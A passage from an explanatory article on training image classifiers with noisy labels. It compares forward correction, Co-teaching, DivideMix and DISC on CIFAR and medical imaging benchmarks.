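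Forward correction suits class-dependent noise, where it beat both GCE and SCE on CIFAR-10. Its weakness is that, in practice, the noise transition matrix has to be estimated using a network trained on the noisy labels. With 100 classes, the matrix has 10,000 entries. At 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, Forward reached 19.1% accuracy with an estimated matrix and 44.6% with the true one.

A single matrix also cannot describe errors that depend on the image. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, two newer methods that estimate a matrix during training scored 8 and 11 points lower than cross-entropy on Kaggle DR+, and 4 and 8 points lower on CheXpert.

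### Selecting low-loss examples

Co-teaching, a selection method, trains two networks, and each picks the examples with the smallest loss for the other to learn from. It usually requires the noise rate to set how many examples to keep. DivideMix splits the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups, then drops the labels of the high-loss group but still trains on its images.

With uniform noise, DivideMix does better than any change of loss. In tests by Li, Xia and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, DivideMix reached 74.1% accuracy, early-learning regularisation 69.5%, their own dynamic loss 64.8% and Co-teaching 59.8%. Each method used its own training settings. With class-dependent noise at the same rate, DivideMix dropped to 52.9% and Co-teaching to 46.7%, while early-learning regularisation fell only to 68.1%. Liu and colleagues, using a different set-up, measured 72.1%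 for DivideMix with the same type and rate of noise.

Selection favours easy examples, and Liu and colleagues point out that these also have small gradients, so learning slows. They add that the selected set may be too narrow for the network to generalise from.

The medical benchmark uses PathMNIST, which has nine tissue types in roughly equal numbers, to isolate the effect of class sizes. At 20% example-dependent noise, Co-teaching and a related method called DISC beat cross-entropy in every class. When the classes were shrunk so that the largest had 100 times as many images as the smallest, both methods still had higher overall accuracy than cross-entropy but did worse on the rare classes. On the retinal images of DRTiD, Co-teaching matched cross-entropy on the first three grades but failed completely on the last two, the most serious. DISC scored close to zero on every grade except healthy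 eyes.

Giving DISC a separate selection threshold for each class, based on the class's size, and adding label smoothing and the reverse term of SCE raised its accuracy in the last epochs from 45.2% to 57.2% on DRTiD, from 54.0% to 68.5% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert. All three changes were made together, so the share of the gain due to the thresholds is unknown. The improved DISC was the best of all the methods at the end of training, but SCE alone was within 1.2 points of it on DRTiD and 0.3 on CheXpert.

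How well sample selection works also depends on why the labels are wrong. Islam and colleagues found that when degraded images caused the label errors, Co-teaching and DivideMix failed in ways they did not when unreliable annotators caused errors at a similar rate. A blurred photograph with a wrong label may look like an ordinary member of the wrong class, and its loss would then be low from the start.
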